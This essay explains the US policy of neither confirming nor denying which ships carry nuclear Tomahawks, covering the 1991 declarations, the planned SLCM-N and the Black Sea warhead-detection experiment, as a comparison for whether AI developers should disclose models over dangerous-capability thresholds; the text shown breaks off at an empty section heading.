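# Secrecy about Nuclear-Armed Tomahawks and Whether AI Developers Should Declare Dangerous Models

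## The nuclear Tomahawk and the AI capability threshold

The Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile that US Navy ships and submarines fire, mostly at targets on land. From the mid-1980s until 1992, some Tomahawks at sea had nuclear warheads, and the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried them. Critics and some legislators want developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to do the opposite and say publicly which of their models could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by making a biological weapon. Whether the Navy's case for silence applies at all to those companies depends first on what the missile was, who knew what about it, and how a company comes to call a model dangerous.

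### One missile, four versions

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet. The Tomahawk launches on a rocket motor, drops it, unfolds its wings and flies on under a small turbofan engine at roughly the speed of an airliner. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that then served Congress, gave a detailed public account of the Cold War Tomahawks in *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), the unclassified summary of a secret study. It named four versions. The TLAM-N (Tomahawk land-attack missile, nuclear) carried a nuclear warhead, the TLAM-C carried a single conventional explosive charge, and the TLAM-D scattered small bomblets. The TASM was for sinking ships, so it did not need the terrain-following guidance that the land-attack versions required.

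The Navy withheld which ships and submarines had a nuclear Tomahawk, the TLAM-N, aboard on a given day, but it did not hide the missile's existence. The designations were public, and the office published an average replacement cost of about $1.3 million a missile for the Tomahawk family, including the nuclear version.

Rough numbers were also public. Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, the office's figures were 527 anti-ship Tomahawks and 975 conventional land-attack ones. *US Navy Instruction Confirms Retirement of Nuclear Tomahawk Cruise Missile*, by Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, says that 350 of the nuclear version were built out of 758 planned. These counts come from different sources and years, so their total is only approximate, but they suggest that fewer than one Tomahawk in five was nuclear. In 1991,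 35 surface ships and 55 submarines could fire the missile, and the Navy planned to increase this to 99 ships and about 90 submarines.

A Tomahawk reaches its ship as an "all-up round", a complete missile with its booster, already sealed in the canister or capsule that goes into the launcher. The nuclear and conventional versions had similar airframes, shared many parts, went into similar canisters and used the same launchers. Someone who watched a canister go aboard, or photographed a row of closed launcher hatches, had little evidence of which version was inside.

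The crew could not convert one version into another at sea, though. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a missile had to be reworked at the factory because the designers had not made the warheads interchangeable. So each missile was either nuclear or conventional from the day it left the plant, and the Navy knew which, even though outsiders could not tell.

### Withdrawal and retirement

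The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025) dates the first deployment of the TLAM-N to the mid-1980s, on surface ships and attack submarines. (Attack submarines hunt ships and other submarines and strike targets on land. Separate ballistic missile submarines carry the long-range Trident missiles.) The TLAM-N could fly about 2,500 kilometers, and no US-Soviet arms control treaty limited it. By Kristensen's count, the Navy had more than 3,700 non-strategic nuclear weapons, which exclude the ballistic missiles, for almost 240 ships and attack submarines in 1987. Most were older bombs, depth charges and short-range rockets, so the Navy's silence about what a ship carried applied to many weapons besides Tomahawks.

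On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced in a televised address that the United States would take all of these weapons off its ships and attack submarines. Eight days later the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a matching withdrawal. Neither asked for inspections. Bush did not explain why he had included naval weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that theories of deterrence had much to do with it. It pointed to US officials' more immediate fear, after the attempted coup in Moscow that August, that Soviet nuclear weapons might slip out of central control.

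The Navy finished unloading in mid-1992. Two years later the Clinton administration stripped all surface ships of the ability to fire nuclear weapons, and kept the TLAM-N only for selected attack submarines to take aboard in a crisis. The missiles stayed in storage on land and never went back to sea, although the Navy continued test-firing the type from submarines through 2005. In 2010 the Obama administration judged that the TLAM-N duplicated other weapons and decided to retire the remaining 260.

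The missile's retirement went almost unnoticed. Kristensen discovered it by comparing two editions of a Navy instruction on responsibility for nuclear weapons. The 2010 edition had a subsection on the TLAM-N that was missing from the new one, dated February 15, 2013. By March 21 he could also report that the government had dismantled all of the missile's warheads, a type called the W80-0. He learned this from a passing mention in a performance review of the Pantex plant in Texas, where the work took place. Outsiders have typically learned about naval nuclear weapons from paperwork like this, and usually late.

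No US Tomahawk is nuclear-armed today. The warhead now in production for the missile, the WDU-36/B, is a conventional explosive. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Expands Tomahawk Warhead Production Capacity at China Lake* (2026) describes a new Navy facility that should be making it at full rate by June 2027. FAS's *Declassified*, a history of US nuclear weapons at sea, reports that only ballistic missile submarines have carried any since the summer of 1992. US destroyers and attack submarines therefore carry no nuclear weapons in 2026, even if a Navy spokesperson declines to say whether they do.

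### The planned successor

That could change in the 2030s. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile, the SLCM-N, to give a president what it called "flexible and low-yield options" in a regional war. The Biden administration tried to cancel the project in 2022, arguing that a low-yield warhead already in service on Trident missiles made the new weapon unnecessary. The Navy said it would also cost too much and arrive too late. Congress still funded the missile, with $25 million for fiscal 2023 and $130 million for fiscal 2024, and ordered the Pentagon to have it operational by September 30, 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2025 Congress added $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for its warhead.

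The defense act that became law in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to deliver a limited number of missiles by September 30, 2032, and keeps the 2034 deadline for the full capability (FAS, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*). In April, Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who ran the Navy office responsible for the program, told a House subcommittee that it was on track for both dates (Wolfe 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). That is the office's own estimate, and Wolfe also called the schedule "extremely aggressive".

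The warhead will be the W80-5, from the same family as the one on the old TLAM-N. Congress first specified a variant of the W80-4, which the Air Force's next cruise missile will carry, but the government's warhead agency sought an option that would disrupt its production lines less. In January 2026, a director at Sandia National Laboratories said that work on the W80-5 was less than a year old (Salem, 2026, *W80-5 "just came up," will go on SLCM-N, weapons directors say*).

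The missile is planned for the Virginia-class attack submarine and the Trump-class battleship, which is still at the planning stage. Wolfe's testimony on fitting the missile to a vessel covers only the submarine. When President Trump announced the battleship in December 2025, the Navy listed the nuclear cruise missile among its weapons in a statement quoted in Seapower's *White House, Navy Announce Trump-Class Battleships* (2025). Putting the missile on a battleship would reverse the 1994 decision to take nuclear weapons off the surface fleet. But the ship's prospects are poor. Outlook India's *Trump-Class Battleships* (2026) reports that the Senate has moved to cut its early funding, and *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes opposition from both parties that was growing even before the Democrats won the November midterm elections.

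Nothing public establishes that the SLCM-N will use the existing Tomahawk airframe, although news coverage often illustrates it with photographs of a Tomahawk. The Navy decided in early 2025 to hold a competition for the missile, and the competition is still open. On September 23, 2026, it awarded five prototype agreements, which Naval Today's *US Navy picks companies for nuclear-armed cruise missile prototypes* (2026) lists. Dynetics, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman will work on the missile, while another Northrop Grumman division and Pacific Engineering will develop its canister. The work should finish by the end of 2027. Raytheon makes the Tomahawk, but its press release, reprinted in Naval News' *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile* (2026), does not mention a Tomahawk airframe. It refers to the company's decades of experience with cruise missiles, calls the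 weapon "next-generation" and says it will be assembled from modular parts.

It is too early to say whether an observer could tell an SLCM-N from a conventional missile by its shape. This may matter less than it seems, because Virginia-class submarines already carry conventional Tomahawks. Once some of them also carry nuclear missiles, an outsider looking at a submarine will again be unable to tell whether it has nuclear weapons aboard, even if the two missiles look nothing alike.

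All this depends on the program surviving. The White House left the missile out of its fiscal 2027 budget request, and Senator Deb Fischer warned that the gap could endanger the deadline, according to Exchange Monitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation process* (2026). The head of the warhead agency had already addressed such worries in Exchange Monitor's *Williams* (2026), saying that the 2025 money was still funding the work and that the agency expected to ask for more in fiscal 2028. Mauroni (2026), in *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, expects the incoming Democratic Congress to kill the project. This is a forecast by an analyst with little sympathy for the missile, but Congress kept the SLCM-N alive when a president wanted it gone, so a change of majority there is a real threat to it.

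### Frontier models and their thresholds

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. The best known come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Engineers train such a model on an enormous quantity of text, computer code and other material, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Its abilities come from this training, whereas engineers write the abilities of ordinary software line by line. Some of the model's abilities surprise its developers.

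Many useful abilities are also dangerous. A model that can help a virologist work out why an experiment failed may be able to do the same for someone growing a pathogen to release it. Finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in. Developers worry most about catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm. They can't tell what a model can do from its design, so they have to test it. They might give it exam questions about laboratory methods, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. In the most direct test, which is also one of the most expensive, researchers give the model to only one of two groups of people and measure how much better that group does at a task that stands in for the harmful one. They call the difference uplift.

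A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will require stronger precautions. Developers need one because a test score alone doesn't determine what they should do. A typical threshold might be that the model could give substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who is trying to make a known biological weapon. The purpose is to set the level in advance, because a company that waits until it has a finished product, a launch date and a competitor a few weeks behind will find it much easier to decide that the results aren't so bad. The large developers each publish their own thresholds, which differ in wording and in what happens when a model crosses one.

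The precautions include safeguards, which stop users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and limit some versions to vetted customers. With safeguards in place, a company may well release a model that is over a threshold. The phrase "dangerous model" can therefore refer either to what the model could do for an attacker without safeguards or to what an attacker can actually get out of the product on sale. Better safeguards widen the gap between the two. If the developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download, the gap nearly closes, because a skilled user can train the refusals away and leave out the filters.

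Outsiders knew the Tomahawk's names but couldn't see whether a given missile was nuclear-armed. Similarly, neither a frontier model's public name nor a month of ordinary use will show a customer what the model could do for a would-be mass murderer. However, the Navy knew for certain which of its missiles were nuclear, whereas a developer has only test results, which can be wrong. The Navy also kept its warheads under guard, while a developer may sell access to its model to millions of strangers. The Navy and its defenders have given reasons for not disclosing which ships were nuclear-armed. Would any of those reasons justify a developer's silence about a model that it believes, or cannot rule out, to be over a threshold for catastrophic misuse?

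## What the Navy declines to say and what it has declared

Under a policy called neither confirm nor deny (NCND), US officials refuse to say whether nuclear weapons are at any particular place or on any particular ship. The policy never stopped them from discussing the nuclear Tomahawk itself, and in 1991 the US government promised to tell the Soviet Union each year how many it planned to have at sea.

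NCND is older than the Tomahawk. Kristensen, writing in Nuclear Brief's *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006), put its age at "nearly 50 years", which dates it to the late 1950s. Other nuclear powers have had similar policies, but the American one is much better documented. The Navy has had written orders on NCND since at least July 1984, about when the first TLAM-Ns went to sea. It reissued them in 1993, 2006, 2014 and 2019, according to the catalogue record of the U.S. Navy's *Release of Information on Nuclear Weapons and on Nuclear Capabilities* (2014). The rule for the whole Defense Department is in an instruction on how to deal with the press and public after a nuclear accident.

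### The scripted answers

That instruction, number 5230.16, is the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023). It contains three scripted replies. Officials asked where nuclear weapons are must answer that the United States will "neither confirm nor deny the presence or absence of nuclear weapons", whether the question names an exact place or only a broad area. For questions about nuclear-capable units, ships, submarines or aircraft, the reply is "We do not discuss the presence or absence of nuclear weapons" aboard particular ones. The third reply, for people who ask why the policy exists, cites military secrecy, deterrence and protection against sabotage and terrorism.

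Officials must give the scripted answer about location "even when such location is thought to be known or obvious". An Air Force spokesperson in Montana therefore has to recite it about missile silos that anyone can find on a map. An exception for obvious cases would be hard to run, because somebody would have to decide which cases were obvious, and a reporter who got a plain "yes" about one base and the script about another could draw conclusions from the difference.

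The words "or absence" matter because if the captain of a ship without nuclear weapons could say so, a captain's refusal to answer would reveal that his ship had them. The Navy spelled out the same reasoning in a 1998 regulation on requests for government records, which the Wordorigins entry *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* reproduces. When the existence of a record was secret, Navy offices had to refuse to say whether they had it, and they had to give the same refusal when they had no such record. Otherwise requesters would soon learn that a refusal meant the record existed.

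The instruction applies to Defense Department organizations, and the scripts are for questions from the public. A president can still announce which nuclear weapons are or aren't at sea, as Bush did in 1991. Diplomats can tell another government in confidence things that a Navy press officer may not tell a newspaper.

### When an officer may or must confirm

All the exceptions in the 2023 instruction concern accidents and other incidents. If a weapon may be endangering the public, through radiation or otherwise, the officer in charge at the scene must confirm that it is there. The officer doesn't need permission first, but must inform the Pentagon's press office, or that of the civilian agency responsible for warheads, as soon as possible.

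The same officer may also choose to confirm or deny the presence of nuclear weapons to reduce or prevent widespread public alarm. This is the only case in which the Department of Defense expressly allows a denial. After a fire on an aircraft, for example, the officer could announce that no nuclear weapons had been aboard.

Abroad, the Pentagon's chief spokesperson or the regional commander may confirm that weapons are present if the foreign government agrees to a request made through the head of the US diplomatic mission. Here too, US officials must notify the public authorities if the weapon may be endangering people.

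The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear-Radiological Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (2015), required officials to confirm the presence or absence of nuclear weapons at incidents in the United States and its territories whenever this was necessary for public safety or to calm widespread alarm. Since 2023, confirmation to calm alarm has been optional, and officials are required to confirm only a weapon's presence, not its absence. However, the wording no longer limits this requirement to US soil.

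The secrecy policy allows disclosure only when silence could get people hurt in the next few hours. Someone living beside a burning weapon is entitled to hear about it, but the risk that a weapon safely stowed in a docked ship might one day have an accident does not entitle the neighbors to know it is there. There is also no exception for a worried mayor or an upcoming election.

### A policy that sailors could not repeat

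After the withdrawal of 1991 and 1992, an awkward Navy rule still barred crews from saying that their own ship had no nuclear weapons.

On February 3, 2006, the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, issued a new edition of its instruction on releasing nuclear information and put it on a public website. The instruction, quoted in Aftergood's *Navy Policy on Release of Nuclear Information* (2006), barred sailors and civilian employees from revealing "any information, rumor, or speculation" about the presence or absence of nuclear weapons on any specific ship, station or aircraft. They could neither volunteer it nor give it in reply to a question, even an indirect one. Yet the same document stated that it was "general U.S. policy not to deploy nuclear weapons" on surface ships, naval aircraft, attack submarines or guided missile submarines. The Federation of American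 Scientists' *Navy Personnel Ordered Not To Discuss Public Nuclear Policy* pointed out that both this edition and the 1993 edition also recorded the removal of the weapons from the ships in 1992.

The Navy issued the new edition to cover four ballistic missile submarines that it was converting to carry conventional Tomahawks and special forces. In doing so it stated publicly, for the first time by Kristensen's account, that these submarines would carry only conventional missiles. The first, the USS *Ohio*, had arrived in Puget Sound the month before. The statement was available online, yet a sailor on the *Ohio* who said the submarine had no nuclear weapons would be disobeying an order.

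The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the ban is about specific ships and the policy is about ships in general, and the word "general" leaves room for an exception that the Navy has not announced. But the Navy had publicly said that it doesn't put nuclear weapons on destroyers, so a reader could easily infer that a particular destroyer had none. The ban mostly kept crews in the habit of not answering. If they had spent thirty years telling visitors that there were no nuclear weapons aboard, it would have been major news when they stopped.

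By 2015 the Defense Department had given its spokespeople a scripted reply to questions about nuclear weapons on ships. They were to state the general policy of not deploying nuclear weapons with ground units or on surface ships, attack submarines or aircraft, and then decline to discuss specific ones. A reporter asking about a destroyer in 2016 would have got a fairly informative answer. In October 2023 the department deleted the policy statement from the script and left only the refusal.

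A plan to return nuclear weapons to sea probably doesn't explain the deletion, since the Biden administration was then trying to cancel the SLCM-N. The department gave no reason in the instruction. If the new missile goes aboard submarines in the 2030s, the Pentagon won't have to remove the old reassurance that year, a change that would have alerted anyone comparing editions. Kristensen discovered that the TLAM-N had gone by making such a comparison.

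### Silence, lying and ambiguity about use

NCND differs from lying because a spokesperson who recites the formula makes no claim about the ship. The 2006 Navy order even prohibited lies on the subject, since personnel were not to "purport to reveal" anything about a ship's weapons. That wording covers a sailor who falsely boasts of a nuclear missile as well as one who truthfully discloses one.

Silence can still leave a false impression uncorrected. Kristensen argues that the policy's real use was to get around opposition to nuclear weapons abroad, including in allied countries whose own rules barred them. This is a serious charge, but it is one of evasion, and it depends on other governments having gone along.

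NCND is also different from warhead ambiguity, which is an observer's inability to tell whether a missile or its carrier is nuclear-armed. Warhead ambiguity came from the Tomahawk's hardware. The Navy could have regularly published a list of nuclear-armed ships without altering any missiles. If nuclear Tomahawks had been twice as long as the others, anyone who saw one could have identified it, even if the Navy said nothing.

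People also confuse NCND with ambiguity about use, meaning a government's vagueness about when it would fire a nuclear weapon. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and it keeps the circumstances vague on purpose. Wirtz and Larsen (2026), in *Back to the Future*, quote the Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy, which described the US posture as meant to complicate every stage of an adversary's decisions, from starting a crisis to using nuclear weapons "on any scale". The United States could maintain this vagueness even if everybody knew where every warhead was. The locations of its missile silos, for example, are public, but the conditions for launching the missiles are secret. China does roughly the reverse. It has long pledged not to use nuclear weapons first while saying little about how many it has or where they are.

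### Five things a government can declare

A government with a nuclear cruise missile can declare that the weapon exists, how many it has, which classes of ship can carry it, which ships are carrying it now, and when it would be used. The United States has treated these five facts in very different ways.

The Navy was open about the weapon's existence, and at times advertised it. *TLAM-N and SLCM-N* (Costlow and Payne, 2023) describes how US officials reassured European allies about the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. The officials argued that the United States could safely give up those missiles because it would still have the TLAM-N, which could only reassure allies who knew the weapon existed. After the TLAM-Ns went into storage, the Navy kept practicing returning them to full service within 30 days. The 2014 edition of the U.S. Navy instruction acknowledges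 that the government had publicly identified some systems as nuclear-capable, but still applies NCND to them. The SLCM-N is discussed even more openly, including in public fights over its budget.

The government was partly open about numbers. Outsiders could estimate how many TLAM-Ns it had built, and it was willing to declare a ceiling on how many would be at sea. But these totals were little help in working out what any one ship carried. If the Navy had spread all 350 of the missiles it built evenly over the 90 ships and submarines that could fire Tomahawks in 1991, each would have had about four. It could also have put them all on a few vessels and left the rest with none.

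The US government has become more open about which ship classes can carry nuclear cruise missiles. In 1991 it was willing to tell Moscow, but not the public, which classes could carry them. Fifteen years later the Navy announced that its converted submarines would not carry them. The Navy now says openly that the Virginia class will carry the SLCM-N, and people debate in print whether other classes should too. *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* (Trachtenberg, 2026) argues against objections to putting the missile on surface ships, including those of Andrew Weber, a former Obama administration official. Trachtenberg was a senior Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, so both men once had to observe NCND, and the policy does not prevent them from having this debate.

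NCND keeps secret which ships have the weapon aboard today. Outside an emergency, the scripts allow no answer about any vessel, whether or not it carries the weapon.

The government states the general purposes of its nuclear weapons but keeps the details of their use secret. For example, it has said that it wants low-yield options from the SLCM-N, but it has not said what an enemy would have to do before a president chose one of them.

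A declaration about one of the five facts can settle another. If the government declares that it has no nuclear cruise missiles at sea, silence about a particular destroyer no longer hides anything about its cruise missiles. If the government declares that it has some, the silence hides whether that destroyer carries any. The United States built this tension between declaration and silence into its arms control policy in the summer of 1991.

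### The 1991 declarations

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles too. The United States refused, arguing that they were not strategic weapons and that nobody could verify a limit on them. As a compromise, the two countries made identically worded declarations outside the treaty, which the US secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister exchanged in Moscow on July 31, 1991. The US government explained them paragraph by paragraph in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*.

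Each government promised to declare each year the maximum number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles it planned to have deployed in each of the next five years. The form was a single sentence with blanks for the year and the number. "Deployed" meant aboard surface ships and submarines. A government could raise or lower its figures each year. In the US government's example, it might declare in 1992 that it planned to deploy 300 missiles in 1994, then change that figure in 1993. Neither side would go above 880 in any year.

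According to the US government, that limit of 880 was higher than any inventory of such missiles that the United States had or planned. The Navy could have put every TLAM-N it ever built to sea and still been 530 below the limit. There was no limit on the number of missiles in storage.

The declarations covered nuclear missiles with ranges over 600 kilometers and left out conventional ones. The Soviet Union also had many nuclear models with shorter ranges, which worried the United States because they could reach American coastal targets. As a compromise, the two governments agreed to confidentially exchange figures on missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometers, which only the Soviet Union had. They also renounced sea-launched cruise missiles with more than one nuclear warhead, which neither side had.

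They agreed to exchange lists of the ships and submarines that could carry the long-range missiles. The lists had to name specific classes, such as "Los Angeles class" or "Arleigh Burke class", because "attack submarine" or "destroyer" was too vague. The two governments would not publish the lists. Washington was thus ready to tell its main nuclear adversary something that it would not tell its own citizens or its allies' voters, so its reason for not publishing can't have been to keep the information from Moscow.

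The commitments were "politically binding", not "legally binding". The US government explained that breaking a legal undertaking violates international law, whereas a state that breaks a political one can expect "an appropriate political response". A state can also withdraw from a political commitment without legal penalty. Because the declarations were not legally binding, they did not need the Senate's approval, and the administration sent them there only for information. There were no inspections. Both sides promised to keep looking for a way to verify the numbers, but by the time of the US analysis they had found none and were not holding talks about it.

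The United States mainly gave away a forecast. Soviet planners would have learned the maximum number of nuclear Tomahawks they might face at sea over the next five years and, from the yearly revisions, whether American plans were growing or shrinking. They could also have cited the declared number against the United States if their intelligence services ever found evidence of more missiles. In return, the United States would get the same from the Soviet navy, which was much more secretive than its own.

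Declaring a ceiling kept secret nearly everything a naval commander would care about. A declared ceiling of 300 would have been consistent with 300 missiles at sea or with 40, and it would not have identified any ship carrying them. The Navy could still have moved missiles between vessels, or between ships and storage, without telling anyone.

Nobody found out how well declaring a total above zero would have coexisted with NCND. Bush announced the withdrawal less than two months after the exchange in Moscow, and the first declarations were not due until START entered into force in December 1994, more than two years after the US Navy had finished unloading. The US government had already said that it would declare zero once the ships were empty, and it expected the same from Moscow. The system was designed to reveal a total while hiding the details, but a ceiling of zero, unlike one of 300,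 also reveals what is on each ship. The declarations were to last only as long as the treaty, which expired in December 2009, so they will not apply to the SLCM-N.

### New wording for a new missile

In *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, published in the Naval War College's journal, Larsen and Wirtz (2025) observe that NCND has lately come with the proviso that current policy does not call for nuclear weapons at sea, and that this proviso looks increasingly unlikely to last. The return of a nuclear cruise missile would make it false, so they ask whether the Navy should change its public statements before the SLCM-N joins its conventional forces.

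*Deterrence Dynamics and Operational Requirements* (Wirtz, 2025), a report sponsored by the Navy's own warfighting development office, recommends that the Navy update its language to keep deterrence credible, suit a changing security environment and conform to the Defense Department's wording. The last aim is the most concrete. The department dropped the sentence about general policy in 2023, four years after the Navy last reissued its own instruction, so conforming would presumably mean that the Navy drops the sentence too.

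There is a good argument for withdrawing the sentence early. NCND is defensible partly because the officials who recite it aren't lying. The Navy would lose that defense if it still declared a general policy against nuclear weapons on attack submarines after the first SLCM-N had gone aboard one. Withdrawing the sentence on the day of the first deployment would announce the deployment. But withdrawing it now also has a drawback, because the sentence is true, will stay true for at least several years, and is the only official reassurance available to a port community that dislikes nuclear weapons. The Navy could instead keep the sentence for surface ships alone. That would remain accurate as long as only submarines carried the missile, but it would confirm that submarines are the place to look for it.

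In their 2026 article, Wirtz and Larsen call a return to robust theater nuclear forces, those meant for a regional war, regrettable but necessary. They acknowledge that mixing nuclear with conventional forces deliberately raises the risk of nuclear war in order to deter one. On that view, an adversary should know that American submarines might have nuclear missiles aboard but not which ones do, and an official statement that they generally have none undermines that uncertainty. Neither author is arguing for more openness for its own sake.

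## Detecting a nuclear warhead aboard a ship

If a navy won't say which of its ships carry nuclear weapons, a rival may still be able to find out by measurement. Looking at the ship isn't enough, because the nuclear and conventional Tomahawks were so alike. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that even loading a cruise missile onto a submarine would probably look the same as loading a torpedo. Satellite images can show how many launch hatches a ship has, which gives a rough upper limit on how many missiles it can have ready to fire, but they can't show which kind of missile is inside.

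A nuclear warhead is radioactive, and some of its radiation gets through a missile's skin and a steel launch tube. In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists took detectors to a Soviet cruiser to find out how close the detectors had to be to pick up this radiation.

### What a warhead emits

As far as anyone outside the weapons programs knows, every nuclear warhead contains at least a few kilograms of uranium-235, plutonium-239 or both. (The numbers identify isotopes, versions of an element that differ in weight.) Only the gamma rays (high-energy photons) and neutrons that these metals emit can be detected more than a few meters away.

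Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. Uranium-235 emits strongly at 186 thousand electron volts, and plutonium-239 at 414 thousand. A detector that measures energy precisely can therefore identify the metal as well as detect radiation. But heavy metals absorb gamma rays well, and those from uranium-235 travel on average only about a millimeter in lead.

The neutrons come almost entirely from plutonium-240, an impurity that makes up about 6 percent of ordinary weapons plutonium and whose nuclei split spontaneously. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990), in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, calculated that a kilogram of such plutonium produces about 56,000 neutrons a second, 55,000 of them from plutonium-240. A kilogram of weapons uranium produces fewer than two. Neutrons get through heavy metals more easily than gamma rays do, so they are the better signal at a distance. But counting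 neutrons doesn't identify their source, and detectors generally count them without measuring their energy.

### Distance, background and shielding

A warhead's neutrons spread out over an ever larger sphere. If it emits $S$ neutrons a second, each square meter at distance $r$ receives $S/4\pi r^2$ of them, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter. Cosmic rays meanwhile produce a natural background, $b$, of about 50 neutrons per square meter per second at sea level. The signal equals the background at

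$$r = \sqrt{\frac{S}{4\pi b}}$$

Fetter and colleagues modeled a warhead with four kilograms of plutonium, which emits about 400,000 neutrons a second, including those added by reactions inside the weapon. By the formula, its signal equals the background at 25 meters. They also modeled a warhead with a uranium core inside a tungsten layer, which emits about 30 neutrons a second. Its signal equals the background about 20 centimeters from the center, still inside the weapon.

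An observer who counts for long enough can detect a signal weaker than the background, because the counts from the warhead grow in proportion to time, while the random fluctuations in the background grow only with the square root of time. But the range increases only with the fourth root of the counting time, so doubling the range takes sixteen times as long. For the plutonium warhead, the study's estimated range was 15 to 40 meters with a one-minute count and 40 to 110 meters with a one-hour count, depending on the size of the detector.

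These figures are upper limits because they assume a known, constant background, and the background around a ship varies. Cosmic rays knock loose extra neutrons when they strike a vessel and its cargo. *Scanning of Vehicles for Nuclear Materials*, a 2014 paper on searching cargo, calls this the "ship effect". The neutron background near a nuclear reactor may be up to a hundred times the normal level. Counting for longer doesn't help when the background differs from one part of the ship to the next, because the observer can't tell a warhead from a section of hull that produces more neutrons.

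Shielding could also hide a warhead. To hide the model plutonium warhead from a hand-held neutron detector one meter away for one minute, a navy would have to surround it with 20 centimeters of lithium hydride weighing at least 300 kilograms. Hiding the gamma rays from a warhead that contains a layer of ordinary uranium would take 600 to 1,200 kilograms of tungsten. A cruise missile could not fly with that much extra weight, but a ship could have a shielded room. A government could also make a warhead harder to detect by removing most of the plutonium-240, at a cost of one to several million dollars a warhead, or by building the uranium-and-tungsten design. Fetter and colleagues doubted that either superpower had such a weapon but conceded that one was probably possible.

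Inspectors can get around some of these problems by sending radiation into the missile. X-rays or gamma rays passed through it reveal dense metal, including any shielding, and a beam of neutrons makes uranium or plutonium split and give off more neutrons. However, X-raying a missile requires access to both sides of it, and a neutron source strong enough to work at a distance is dangerous to people nearby. Neither method is much use on a warship unless the captain agrees to the inspection.

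Recent reports of detecting warheads from kilometers away concern space. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (2025) calculates that a small satellite could detect a thermonuclear weapon aboard another satellite from four kilometers in about a week. Meduza's July 2026 explainer, *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space*, puts the time at about an hour from one kilometer, which roughly fits the fourth-root rule. The method relies on high-energy protons in the Earth's radiation belts knocking neutrons out of the warhead. It doesn't work at sea because the belts are far above any ship.

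### The Black Sea experiment

During the START talks, the Soviet government proposed a joint experiment to test the American claim that nobody could verify a limit on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. According to a Soviet article translated in JPRS's *Science & Technology USSR* (1991), a US government translation series, Washington refused, arguing that a navy could shield its warheads, hide them below deck or keep them on shore until a crisis. The US Navy also didn't want Soviet inspectors on its ships, and the Department of Energy worried that the inspectors' measurements would reveal how American warheads were built.

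The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, then arranged the experiment privately with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the Soviet navy provided the cruiser *Slava*. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, described the experiment in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*. On July 5, 1989, the ship lay off Yalta with a nuclear-armed antiship missile in the front tube on the starboard side and its other fifteen cruise missile tubes empty. The Soviet hosts told the visitors which tube held the missile and said there were no other nuclear weapons aboard.

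The scientists were checking whether their instruments would register a warhead whose position they already knew, which is much easier than searching a ship for one. Fetter and von Hippel, in *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead*, acknowledged that the warhead was easy to detect because its launcher was unshielded and stood in the open above the deck. Allowing the measurement was still a remarkable concession, because by their account neither government had ever before knowingly let anyone but its own technicians bring a high-resolution gamma-ray detector close to one of its warheads.

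The Americans placed a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimeters from the warhead, and counted gamma rays for 24 minutes. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393 counts a second there, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck about 30 meters away. The gamma-ray energies identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

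The team then estimated how far away the detector could have been. Measuring only total radiation would have given a range of 13 to 20 meters if the background were perfectly even. But the background on the *Slava* varied by a factor of about two within 30 meters, which cut the range to between two and five meters, and a larger detector or longer count could not extend it. Measuring radiation at the particular energies emitted by uranium-235 and plutonium-239 avoided most of the background problem, because hardly anything else on a ship emits radiation at those energies. With a ten-minute count, the estimated range was four meters above the tube. To the side, it was 1.5 meters for the uranium and three for the plutonium. In front of the tube, where the lid blocked less radiation, it was six meters for the uranium and twelve for the plutonium.

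The Department of Energy's worry about design secrets was mostly unfounded for a measurement like this one. When the team tried to reconstruct the warhead from the readings, many designs fitted, with from three to six kilograms of plutonium. But the team did learn from traces of uranium-232 that the Soviet Union had made the warhead partly from uranium recovered from reactor fuel. Cochran also thought that a series of readings a few centimeters apart might have revealed whether the weapon had two stages and how far apart they were. He suggested that inspectors use a detector that recorded only a few agreed energies.

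### The helicopter

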